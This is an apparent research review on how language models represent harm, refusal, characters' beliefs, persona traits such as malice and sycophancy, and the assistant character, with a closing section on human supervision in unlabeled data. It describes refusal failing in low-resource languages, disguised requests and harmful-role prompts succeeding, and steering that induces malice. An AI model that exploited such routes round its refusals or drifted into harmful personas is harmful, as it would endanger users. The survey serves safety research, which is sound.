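In a well-behaved assistant, harmful requests and refusals nearly always occur together, which makes harmfulness and refusal hard to separate. To separate them, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful instructions that instruct models accepted and harmless ones that the models refused. They compared the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn.

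The model's representation of an accepted harmful instruction was closer to those of other harmful instructions at the end of the instruction. It was closer to those of accepted harmless instructions by the end of the prompt. Harmless instructions that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. The representation at the end of the instruction therefore seems to reflect harm, while the one at the end of the prompt seems to reflect whether the model is about to refuse. But the same pattern would appear if the model's judgement of harm changed between the two positions.

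Zhao and colleagues therefore steered models with each direction. Adding either the harm direction from the first position or the refusal direction from the second made models refuse harmless instructions. To distinguish the two, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* describes a test that appends a question to the instruction, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model must answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harm direction to a harmless instruction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

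The result for the harm direction is more convincing, because the model moved towards a word of agreement, the opposite of a refusal. The result for the refusal direction is ambiguous, because the direction could favour "No" as a natural word for turning someone down, without any change in the model's judgement of harm. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test with the harm direction and flipped 33% of replies on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an initial effect of 23% disappeared in a stricter version that used random directions of the same length as a control.

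The angle between the harm and refusal directions depends on where one measures them. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the cosine between them in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct peaks around layer 12 and then falls through the late layers. It also found harm and refusal directions with a similar structure in five families of instruct models. In GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model, Reblitz-Richardson measured a cosine of only 0.16, nearly a right angle, between the harm direction at the end of the instruction and the later refusal signal. But when Reblitz-Richardson computed both directions at the end of the instruction, from largely the same prompts, the cosine was 0.977. Within the model's written reasoning, it was 0.49.

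Refusal can depend on harm even when the two signals are at right angles, because a network can read harm at one position and write the decision at another, along a different direction. Reblitz-Richardson tested what the decision depends on in OLMo-3, using 42 pairs of matched requests. Copying internal states from one request to its partner shifted both the refusal signal and a signal for moral judgement. Copying only the harm direction reproduced 33% of the full effect on refusal. Copying 16 moral directions reproduced 24% of the effect on refusal but 66% of the effect on moral judgement.

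Refusal in OLMo-3 seems to respond to harm and to little other moral content. The evidence is limited, because the difference between refusal and judgement was not statistically clear and OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in one test. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the moral directions accounted for 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, so different model families may base refusal on different information.

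### Harmful requests in 23 languages

If recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, a model could recognise that a request is harmful and still fail to refuse it. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, looked for this in three instruct models. They grouped 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages such as English and Chinese, 78.9% in seven medium-resource languages, and 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba. From high- to low-resource languages, the refusal rate fell most for Qwen2.5-7B, from 85.6% to 28.8%, and least for Gemma 2 9B, from 94.5% to 70.3%.

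To test whether the models failed to understand the requests, Aziz and colleagues computed a harm direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in the others. The AUC for separating harmful from harmless prompts was above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the model refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful prompts.

The scores themselves were lower for harmful prompts in low-resource languages. Suppose a model refuses whenever the score exceeds 5. If harmful prompts average 8 in English and 4 in Yoruba, while harmless ones average 0 and −4, the two groups are equally far apart in both languages, but the model will refuse most harmful prompts only in English. Aziz and colleagues tested this explanation by adding the harm direction to the model's activations. Refusal recovered in many cases, and low-resource languages needed a larger addition. When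 they used a classifier's verdict to decide how to adjust activations along the direction, the difference between refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts rose to 54.5 percentage points, from about 34 without intervention.

The model still did not refuse some harmful prompts, and the separation was weaker in some languages, so poor understanding may account for part of the gap. Aziz and colleagues computed their "harm" direction at the final token, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations mainly reflect refusal, so the direction may represent both harm and refusal. But it distinguishes harmful prompts that the model goes on to answer, so it can't reflect only the model's decision about whether to refuse.

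Chua and colleagues report a related failure. When a disguised request elicits a harmful reply, the model's activations often signal harm while it writes the reply, even if they did not while it read the prompt. They then fine-tuned models so that harm and refusal signals would rise together, which cut the average success rate of attacks to less than a quarter of its previous level on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The training also included example refusals, which may explain part of the drop.

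### Base models that refuse

Base models sometimes refuse harmful instructions, although researchers commonly assumed that models learn to refuse only in post-training. In a 2024 experiment, three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 1 7B) refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful instructions, compared with 90% for their chat versions. An answer counted as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry".

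The experimenters then computed refusal directions from 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, in both the base and the chat models. Adding either direction to the base models raised their refusal rate on harmful requests above 88%, but also made them refuse harmless requests. The base models could therefore already turn such a signal into a refusal. Removing the direction suggested that the base and chat versions share a mechanism for Qwen and Gemma, but not for Llama 1.

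Llama 1 is the most informative of the three, because its pretraining data predates ChatGPT. Its base model refused about half of the requests and tended to give short, blunt answers, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Steering with the base model's own direction often produced what the experimenters called incompetent refusals, in which the model claims not to understand or not to be able to help. Phrases like "I don't know how to do that" are common on the internet, so a base model can learn them without learning that anyone should refuse a dangerous request. The model was also generally weak and sometimes repeated the instruction, which makes its refusals harder to interpret.

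Commenters objected that the other two, Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, may not be base models in the ordinary sense. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe text. If a filter removes documents in which someone answers a dangerous question, refusals will make up a larger share of the remaining replies. Alibaba reported that it pretrained Qwen2 partly on instruction data and synthetic text from earlier Qwen models, and the commenters suspected it had done the same with Qwen 1.5. Chat transcripts in pretraining data could have a similar effect.

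In reply, one of the experimenters tested Pythia 12B, which was trained on a public collection of text called the Pile. It refused 13% of harmful requests, though it often produced nonsense. When the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though many of the refusals were incompetent. A base model's refusal rate therefore depends heavily on the character the prompt sets up. One commenter said a base model would probably predict fewer scruples from a henchman than from an assistant.

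*Safety Pretraining* (2025) provides direct evidence that pretraining data can change this behaviour. Before any instruction tuning, a standard base model completed 44% of unsafe prompts, while one whose pretraining was designed for safety completed 11%. Refusal in a base model is therefore weak evidence that refusal emerges from ordinary text. The 13% on Pythia is better evidence, although it comes from one prompt format and a weak model.

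### Why the base direction fails in the instruct model

Du and colleagues tested the reverse transfer, from base to post-trained models. They computed each model's refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. The base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of both post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They then added the directions while the models read 100 harmless prompts. The table gives the percentage of these prompts that each model refused.

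| Model steered | No steering | Own direction | Base model's direction | SFT model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% | 98% |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base direction transfers poorly. This is clearly right for the instruct model, but the 85% for the SFT model shows that a direction can work well despite a low cosine with the model's own. The SFT model comes from Tülu 3, a separate project that started from the same base, so it is not an earlier stage of the instruct model, and the two differ in training data as well as stages. The contrast between 85% and 8% therefore doesn't show that the later stages of post-training moved refusal away from its original form. Despite these differences, the SFT direction worked almost perfectly in the instruct model, so the two projects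 produced largely interchangeable refusal signals.

These results contradict the 2024 experiment less directly than they seem to. Both found that directions from post-trained models work in base models. Du and colleagues found that directions from base models transfer poorly to chat models, but the 2024 experiment didn't show that they work equally well there. The choice of models explains less of the difference, since Du and colleagues also found poor transfer in Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, two of the three models used in 2024. The prompts and formats also differed, which may partly explain why the base model of Llama-3.1-8B refused only 21% of harmful prompts, against an average of 48% in the earlier experiment.

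Refusal directions may transfer better from instruct models to base models than the reverse because they are found by comparing harmful with harmless prompts, regardless of how the model answers. Llama's instruct model refused 98% of the harmful test prompts and none of the harmless ones, so its direction combines harm with refusal. The base model complied with most harmful prompts, so its direction probably reflects mainly harm, or the wording of harmful prompts. The instruct direction would then push a base model towards phrases like "I'm sorry", which it can readily continue, while the base direction would push an instruct model towards them much less.

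Under this explanation, adding the base model's direction should have produced more than 8% refusals. Zhao and colleagues found that adding a harm direction makes instruct models refuse, and Tsatsos found that a harm probe from the base model still works on the instruct model. The low rate may come from where activations were measured. Tsatsos averaged them over the last eight tokens of the request itself, with no chat markers, while Du and colleagues searched all positions and layers for the most effective direction. Laubrock's probes showed a similar difference between positions. The base direction may also have been too weak, because a model whose activations for harmful and harmless prompts lie closer together yields a shorter direction. Adding the base direction at several strengths, at the end of the instruction, would test both explanations.

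### Is the link to refusal new?

Zhou and colleagues looked for the link between recognising harm and refusing by translating activations halfway through the network into the words they would produce if the network stopped there. In the chat version of Llama 2 7B, harmful questions produced negative or apologetic words from about layer 16, and ordinary questions produced positive ones. In the base model, both kinds of question produced the same formatting words, such as "answer". Across seven chat models, a small sample, those whose middle layers gave more consistent words resisted attacks better (the correlation with attack success was −0.81). Together with the accuracy of classifiers trained on the early layers, these results support the idea that alignment training connects an existing ability to recognise harm to refusal.

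The small amount of safety training needed fits this account. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) reports that harmful answers began to decrease with 100 safety examples among 20,000 ordinary instructions, and that 500 to 1,000 were enough for a large reduction. So few examples would be unlikely to teach a model what counts as harmful, but they could teach it to act on a distinction it already makes. They might also be enough to strengthen an existing tendency to refuse, so the result doesn't distinguish rewiring from selection.

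Reblitz-Richardson argues that alignment training does something closer to constructing the refusal direction. In OLMo-3, the base model's refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.155 with the final model's, about twice that of a matched random baseline. The similarity stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 over 13 late pretraining checkpoints, even as the base direction settled into its final form. Repeated estimates of each direction agreed closely, so noise doesn't explain the low value. The moral subspace changed much less, with a similarity of 0.757 between its versions before and after SFT. This is a fairer comparison than the 0.999 that Reblitz-Richardson cites, which measures the moral subspace's stability within pretraining.

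However, a low cosine can't establish that post-training constructed the refusal direction. Post-training might instead have connected refusal to a direction the base model already used for something else, such as writing apologies. Steering the base model with the final model's direction would help to decide this. In the models where researchers have tried it, this steering makes the base model refuse, which is evidence against construction. Reblitz-Richardson doesn't report this test for OLMo-3.

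The refusal direction also depends on the training method. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, fine-tuned each of three base models in three ways: SFT, SFT on written reasoning about whether a request is safe, and ORPO, a relative of DPO. In every model, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from the other two. The SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than to the direction from SFT on reasoning. If post-training only amplified a refusal mechanism that the base model already had, we would expect the three directions to be more alike. ORPO needed a somewhat different dataset, but the two forms of SFT used the same prompts.

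The methods also produced different mistakes. On one set of harmful prompts, the base model of Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers 65.5% of the time, compared with 34.3% after SFT, 6.7% after training with reasoning and 1.2% after ORPO. But its refusals of safe XSTest prompts rose from 6.0% to 59.6% with SFT, 42.8% with reasoning and 34.4% with ORPO. These refusals look like the errors Tsatsos's probes made on prompts that only sound dangerous, so the model may have learned to refuse partly based on how harmful a prompt sounds. Training doesn't have to have this effect, since Gemma 2 9B, after training with reasoning, refused only 0.8% of the safe prompts and gave unsafe answers to 7.9% of the harmful ones.

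Nguyen and colleagues also found that early layers affected refusal in nearly all their fine-tuned models, and they take this as a sign that harm concepts come from pretraining. Their evidence is indirect, because they tested the layers of the fine-tuned models, not the base models. The probes of Zhou and colleagues and of Tsatsos support the claim better. Zhou and colleagues included a model from before ChatGPT but did not control for vocabulary. Tsatsos did, but tested only recent models whose pretraining data may include text written by AI assistants.

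The evidence therefore suggests that base models already recognise harm, at least roughly, and that post-training changes how this leads to refusal. Recent base models already refuse some harmful requests, and refuse more when steered, so "pure rewiring" overstates what post-training does to them. The description fits Llama 1 and Pythia better, because their refusals are often just claims of incompetence. Zhao and colleagues studied only instruct models, so these experiments have not yet shown that a harm direction in a base model changes its judgement of harm separately from its refusals. Asking Pythia their question about harm, while applying a direction computed from XSTest, would test this in a model with public training data and no ChatGPT text to copy.

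## Do base language models represent agents with beliefs, goals and characters?

As Pythia 12B's refusals showed, a base model's output depends on who seems to be writing the text. To continue the text well, the model may need some representation of that person, including their beliefs, goals and character.

### Why predicting text rewards modelling its writers

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that next-word prediction encourages models to represent agents. Documents on the web contradict one another, but each is mostly consistent because one person with one set of beliefs and aims wrote it. A model that can infer from the opening what kind of person is writing will predict the rest better. Andreas claims that current models sometimes form partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's writer and characters, and that these representations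 affect what the models write.

Andreas illustrates the claims with an artificial encyclopaedia. A third of its authors believe a set of propositions A, a third believe a different set B, and a third believe both. Each article lists ten propositions that its author believes. Andreas trained a small recurrent network, an older design that reads one item at a time, on 10,000 of these articles without author labels.

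Suppose the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. A model that ignores authorship should assign a probability of 0.5 to the next proposition coming from A, giving a loss of 0.69 when it does. After five propositions from A, a model that tracks authorship can raise the probability to 0.985, which reduces the loss to 0.015.

A linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth proposition identified the type of author for 98% of new articles. An ideal reader would do about as well under the same assumptions, because an author who believes everything writes all five propositions from a single set one time in 16, and then looks like an author who believes only that set. When Andreas started the network from its average activation for articles by believers in A, it wrote articles consistent with A 89% of the time. The network therefore represented the author, and the representation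 could control what it wrote.

Andreas describes similar evidence from real text, though for something simpler than a belief. Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a language model on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single unit in the model predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, and fixing that unit at a high or low value controlled whether the model wrote praise or complaints.

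The evidence on goals is less direct. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful professor raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58% on questions that invite common misconceptions. A prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%. Neither prompt contained information about the questions, so the models must have adjusted their answers to the kind of speaker. But they could have done this by recognising a type of document, without representing a speaker's goal of telling the truth.

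### Representing an agent and being one

The encyclopaedia network can write like a believer in A, but it has no beliefs of its own about the propositions, because its next article may contradict the last one. Andreas therefore describes language models as models of agents, rather than treating the model as a whole as an agent with something to communicate.

The same distinction applies to fiction. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story completed by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. Completing the story requires information about David's ambition and Linda's ignorance of it, but it doesn't require the network to have goals of its own. Marks and colleagues consider it sensible to attribute beliefs and goals to David but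 problematic to attribute them to the network.

The network could also have goals of its own. Marks and colleagues contrast two views. In one, the network is an agent that plays characters for its own hidden reasons. In the other, it resembles a simulation engine that computes what each character would probably do and has no aims beyond that. They leave open which is closer to the truth. Finding a malicious character among a model's representations doesn't show which view is right, because on either view the model would be able to represent one. Such a character still matters for safety, because a network that acts it out can do harm whether or not the network has goals of its own.

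### What a character believes

A model that tracks only the facts of a story will usually be right about what the characters believe, since most of their beliefs are true. Psychologists use false-belief tests to distinguish tracking beliefs from tracking only facts. In one passage, David stores wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. A reader who tracks David's beliefs will expect him to look in the garage when he comes back for the wine, while one who tracks only where the wine is will expect him to look in the fridge.

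Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for this difference inside two models. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a jug with oat milk, a coworker replaces it with almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The story ends with a statement about what the jug contains. Zhu and colleagues trained probes to read whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it. Whether she believes it depends on both the statement and whether she saw the swap, so a probe can't succeed by detecting only one of them.

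They trained a separate probe on each attention head, a component that moves information between words. Many of the probes could predict whether the statement was true. Most predicted Noor's belief no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate.

Steering Mistral-7B along a direction for "believed but false" raised its accuracy on false-belief questions from 33% to 66% and lowered it on true-belief questions from 95% to 85%. A random direction had almost no effect, but a direction for the character's belief alone didn't help either. The improvement may therefore come partly from correcting a tendency to answer with what is actually true.

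Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how models answer questions about what a character believes. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. At each drink's position in the text, the model stores which character and container go with that drink, identifying both by order of mention. When it reaches the question, it uses the character and container named there to find the matching drink's position, then retrieves the drink's name.

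They tested this by copying activations from a second story, which had different drinks and mentioned the characters and containers in the opposite order. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, copying the last token's activation between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer", the other drink in the original story. At that stage, the activation therefore carried a position rather than a word. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea", a drink from the second story. When a story mentions that one character can watch the other, the model also adds what the observer saw to the observer's beliefs.

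This is good evidence that the model's own computation depends on the representation, although Prakash and colleagues used only stories that the model answered correctly. They also studied only instruct models, and both models that Zhu and colleagues studied were also post-trained. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence from later work that belief representations become more reliable with model size and with instruction tuning. Results from post-trained models may therefore overstate what base models represent.

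### False beliefs in base models

The evidence on base models comes mostly from their answers rather than their activations. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open base and instruct models on 192 passages like the one about the wine. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the two locations. In 14 of the models, these probabilities depended on whether the character had seen the move. The best models, including the base version of OLMo 2 13B, were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people. Larger models did better, but instruction tuning made no significant difference.

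*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) used the same passages to study how this ability develops in OLMo 2. The table shows accuracy at the end of pretraining for two endings, "David goes to get the wine from the" and "David thinks the wine is in the". Chance accuracy is 50%.

| Base model | David was away, "goes to get" | David was away, "thinks" | David was watching, "goes to get" | David was watching, "thinks" |
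|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 25.0% | 29.2% | 77.1% | 75.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.2% | 56.2% | 100.0% | 68.8% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 54.2% | 93.8% | 89.6% | 18.8% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 83.3% | 97.9% | 75.0% | 35.4% |

The word "thinks" makes the three larger models more likely to choose the old location, even when David watched Marta move the wine. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from ordinary usage, because people tend to write "David thinks" when David is wrong and "David knows" when he is right. A model could therefore score 93.8% on false beliefs largely by responding to the word "thinks".

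We can remove this effect by measuring how much more often a model chooses the old location when David was away than when he was watching. With "goes to get", the difference is 58 percentage points for the 32B model, 44 for the 13B model, and at most 4 for the two smaller ones. With "thinks", it is 33 points for the 32B model and 12.5 for the 13B model. The larger base models therefore respond to what David knows, but the wording can hide this.

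Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, found that tracking false beliefs requires both a large model and a lot of training text. Pythia models, which were trained on at most about a tenth as much text as OLMo 2, stayed at chance at every size. Kouwenhoven and colleagues report that OLMo 2 handled most grammar after 0.05% of its training text, but did better than chance on false beliefs only after 12.5%.

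Rivière and colleagues also tested how coherently the 13B model tracked a story. When the passage ended with "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the model favoured the garage, although Marta had moved the wine to the fridge herself. It made this mistake more often when David had a false belief, as if it were attributing his belief to her. It could usually identify who had moved the object, but not who had put it in its first location. These results look more like the product of partial cues than of a separate record of each character's beliefs.

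Rivière and colleagues found that SFT and DPO improved the 13B model mainly on false-belief cases without the word "thinks", where base models are weakest. Trott and colleagues found no overall effect of instruction tuning, possibly because they averaged over all the conditions. None of these studies trained a probe for a character's belief on a base model, so the evidence doesn't show whether the larger base models hold more information about beliefs than their answers reveal.

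### Extracting character traits from a base model

Characters' beliefs change from scene to scene, but traits such as cruelty usually last throughout a text. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied when models begin to represent such traits. They used persona vectors, which are directions that strengthen a trait when added to a model's activations. Researchers had developed the method on post-trained models, which they could instruct to be malicious. Base models may not follow instructions, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues gave them a text to continue instead.

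Each text describes a character called Alex in the third person and then introduces a situation. For malice, one version describes Alex as intent on causing harm and another as devoted to human wellbeing. Both continue with a phrase such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". The texts for each trait combine 20 situations with five pairs of descriptions.

A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, then judged each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Moskvoretskii and colleagues kept those that passed both thresholds and averaged the activations over the words that the base model had written. The persona vector $v$ is the average for malicious continuations minus the average for kind ones. To steer a model, they changed its activation $h$ at one layer:

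$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Here $\mu$ is the typical length of an activation in the model being steered, and $c$ sets the strength. Activations vary in length during training, so without this scaling a vector could seem stronger just because the model's activations had changed length.

They repeated the procedure at 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B for malice, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), impoliteness and humour. They tested each vector on 20 neutral situations not used to extract it.

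### From the first checkpoints to the assistant

The first usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. At earlier checkpoints, the model's text was incoherent or did not express the trait, so there was nothing to average. The model could therefore represent traits earlier than the method can detect.

The traits developed at different rates. The malice vector's effect levelled off by about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector barely worked even at the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that malice is common and simple in web text and that humour requires a better grasp of context. But OLMo-3 was trained on more than 5 trillion tokens, so the 0.22% of pretraining needed before the method could find the malice vector is at least 11 billion tokens. The vector was therefore near full strength almost as soon as it could be found, and most of its growth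 may have happened earlier.

Steering the final base model with the malice vector raised the average malice score moderately, from 1.5 to 12.7 out of 100. The change varied widely (standard deviation 26.5), which suggests that a minority of continuations became clearly malicious while many changed little.

Vectors from the base checkpoints also steered the post-trained versions of OLMo-3, even though those versions answer users in a chat format rather than describing Alex. Only impoliteness became harder to induce after SFT. Malice and sycophancy did so after DPO, and the final stage of reinforcement learning added little. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts how strongly the model expresses it.

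They repeated the study on Apertus-8B, whose earliest available checkpoint comes 1.4% of the way through pretraining. That checkpoint already yielded usable vectors. Vectors from pretraining again steered the instruct model, and did so more easily than in OLMo-3. Humour was also easier to induce in Apertus-8B, so the late development of humour may be specific to OLMo-3.

### Does post-training inherit the same direction?

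The transfer to post-trained models would be hard to explain if post-training had built these traits from nothing. But it doesn't show that a single direction formed early and persisted. In OLMo-3, the earliest vectors have a cosine of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining. That is far higher than expected for random directions in thousands of dimensions, so the early and late vectors share something, but less than a tenth of the early vector's squared length lies along the final one.

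Vectors can also steer towards the same trait without pointing in the same direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this for malice on the final base model, using a conversation involving Alex and a story about him as well as descriptions. The three resulting vectors had cosines below 0.5 with one another, but each raised malice in all three formats, though one of the nine effects was not statistically significant. The vector from descriptions worked slightly better on conversations than the vector from conversations did. If many directions can make a model more malicious, an early vector's success doesn't prove that the assistant still uses that vector's direction. Du and colleagues similarly found that a base model's refusal direction worked well in an SFT model despite having a low cosine with the SFT model's own refusal direction.

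Apertus is a counterexample for malice. Malice vectors extracted before the model had trained on 13 trillion of its about 15 trillion tokens barely steered the instruct model. The instruct model may still have inherited its representation of malice from late in pretraining.

The vectors may also represent something other than character. They are averages over whole continuations, and texts about cruel people also differ from texts about kind people in topic and vocabulary. The vectors transfer to assistants that speak for themselves, which suggests that they capture more than a way of writing about Alex, but a direction for harmful content in general might transfer too.

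The same language model selected the continuations for the vectors and scored the steered text, so any bias in its judgments would enter twice. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced it with a judge from another company, the new vectors had cosine similarities of at least 0.93 with the old ones for all four traits, which makes this less of a concern. They also checked the judge's scores against human ratings. The two models could still rely on similar textual signs of malice.

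All of this evidence comes from steering, which doesn't show that an assistant uses the directions when nobody adds them. One could test this with sycophancy, which assistants sometimes show unprompted. The case for inheritance would be much stronger if removing the base model's sycophancy direction made the assistant less sycophantic and removing other directions of similar size did not.

The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that, by the end of pretraining, the base model has directions for several traits that still work in the assistant made from it. The evidence that these directions were already in place after 0.22% of pretraining is weaker.

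### The Assistant Axis

The assistant is also a character, and it could have come from pretraining or post-training. To look for it, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, instructed three post-trained models to play each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester, ghost and consultant, while answering 240 questions. They averaged the activations for each role into a vector, then looked for the directions along which these vectors differ most.

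In all three models, the most important direction has theatrical or fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at one end, and reviewers, analysts and consultants at the other. The default assistant lies close to the professional end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as the assistant's average activation minus the average activation over the roles the model fully adopted.

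Steering along the axis changes how firmly a model stays in the assistant character. When Lu and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B away from the assistant and instructed it to be an economist, it invented a childhood in São Paulo. Without steering, requests to play a harmful character succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time. Steering towards the assistant significantly reduced that rate.

Models also drifted away from the assistant end without any steering, mainly in conversations about users' emotional problems or about the nature of AI. Lu and colleagues limited this drift by correcting the activation only when its position on the axis fell below a set minimum. This reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on capability tests.

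To test whether the assistant axis exists before post-training, the researchers took it from the instruct versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base models, which then completed phrases such as "My job is to". When steered towards the assistant, the base models described more supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist or consultant, and fewer religious or spiritual purposes. After "I would describe myself as", they used words like "friendly" and "helpful" more often.

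Lu and colleagues infer that the assistant mainly inherits from helpful human characters and that post-training adds associations such as being an AI. The direction comes from the instruct model but already has a meaning in the base model, so post-training probably didn't create it from scratch. But the direction also separates plain, professional prose from theatrical prose. A direction that represented only professional writing would also make consultants more likely, so the result doesn't prove that the base model has one representation of a helpful person.

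A second comparison is between the axes from base and post-trained models, which Anthropic's summary of the research describes as very similar. The base version of Gemma read answers that the instruct version had written, and the main directions of difference between roles were nearly identical in the two versions. The base model can therefore distinguish these characters when it reads them. But both versions processed the same text, so some of the similarity could come from the text itself. A stricter test would have the base model write its own characters, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues did.

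### What base models represent about AI systems

A base model's training data includes text about AI systems as well as people. Marks and colleagues note that some of the features that become active in assistants also activate on text about chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa. But representing an AI in a story is different from representing that an AI is writing the current text. People wrote most of the training data, so representing itself as the writer would rarely help a base model predict the next word.

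*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) tracked how OLMo 2 1B wrote about being an AI across 24 pretraining checkpoints. When the base model described itself as an AI in the first person, it was writing a story 74% of the time. It could play a chatbot that denies having feelings when a story called for one, but it did not do so by default. Given the opening "As an AI language model, I don't have", the base model gave "access" a probability of 0.96 and "feelings" only 0.0013. It seems to have treated the sentence as ordinary English about lacking something. SFT alone changed the probability of this completion by a factor of about 200.

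This suggests that the AI was mostly a character in this model before post-training, and that the model came to speak as an AI by default only later. This agrees with what Lu and colleagues inferred from the Assistant Axis. But OLMo 2 1B is very small, and it answered fewer than a third of the false-belief questions correctly, while the 32B version answered more than 80% correctly. Larger base models may therefore also represent more about AI systems.

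A correct self-representation is also harder to define for a language model than for a human character. A human character has one body and one life, whereas the same network can run on many machines and hold many conversations at once. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) argues that a language model therefore has no single natural boundary around itself. Its "I" could refer to the weights, to one conversation or to the assistant character, and both pretraining and post-training shape which of these the model adopts.

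The belief studies suggest a way to test how a base model represents what an AI knows about its own situation. Researchers could write matched stories in which an AI either does or doesn't know that its developers are about to retrain it, and train a probe on the model's activations to distinguish the two cases. They could then apply the probe, unchanged, to stories about a human employee who does or doesn't know about a planned dismissal. If the probe worked on both sets of stories, the base model would seem to represent the AI's knowledge much as it represents a human character's. If it worked only on the AI stories, the model might represent an AI's situation separately, unless the probe had just learned the vocabulary of those stories.

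## How much human supervision is hidden in unlabeled data?

Base models learn about harm, lies and characters from text that people wrote, selected and filtered. Nobody labelled that text for a model, but some of these choices have much the same effect as labels. When researchers find a concept in a base model, they still have to ask how much human judgement the training data contained.

### The people behind an unlabeled photograph

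Lao (2026) argues in *Position* that in computer vision, training without labels still involves human supervision. An object usually sits in the middle of a photograph because a photographer aimed the camera at it, and dataset builders then choose which photographs to keep. Even in ordinary web searches for "tiger" and "cup", Lao found that most of the tigers were centred and in standard poses, and many of the cups had their handles on the right.

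Training objectives also depend on human choices. DINO and SimCLR train a model to produce similar vectors for two altered views of one photograph, which makes sense only if both views show the same thing. In a close-up of a dog, two crops will probably both contain part of the dog. In a street scene, one may contain a cyclist and the other a shop window, and training still pushes their vectors together. People also choose the alterations, such as mirroring, which is harmless for photographs of dogs but can reverse the meaning of a road sign.

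Lao illustrates the effect with DINO-family models, measuring the accuracy of a linear classifier on ImageNet. Accuracy rises with the amount of training data when the images centre on objects, but drops when training uses more generic images. Lao attributes this to the training objective, which treats two views of an image as the same thing even when they show different things. But ImageNet's photographs also mostly centre on one object, so the result could also arise because object-centred training data resemble the test more closely. Testing the same models on crowded scenes would help to separate the two explanations. Under either explanation, people's choice of photographs accounts for part of what the networks seem to learn on their own.

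DINO learned from photographs that people chose to take, which may partly explain the object outlines that Caron and colleagues found in it. Video from a child's head camera is closer to unselected data, although a child also turns towards whatever looks interesting. When Orhan and colleagues trained a network on such video, it formed few visible groups of actions until they added labels. However, they had only 194 hours of video, so the small amount of data may be the reason, rather than the lack of a photographer.

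The distinction between supervised and unsupervised learning may be more than a matter of wording, even if every learning system depends on human choices. Lao accepts that learning without assumptions is impossible, but thinks researchers should say which assumptions they rely on. Some structure in images also doesn't come from people's preferences. For example, objects move separately from their background, and a network can learn depth from geometry.

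When the assumptions go unstated, researchers can credit the wrong cause. Lao examined 287 papers with "unsupervised" in the title from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, and found that a growing share relied on networks already pretrained elsewhere. If a new method finds objects using DINO's features, the ability may come from DINO and the well-framed photographs it was trained on. Researchers can make the same mistake with a language model if they credit next-word prediction with something people put into the text.

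### Text that names what it describes

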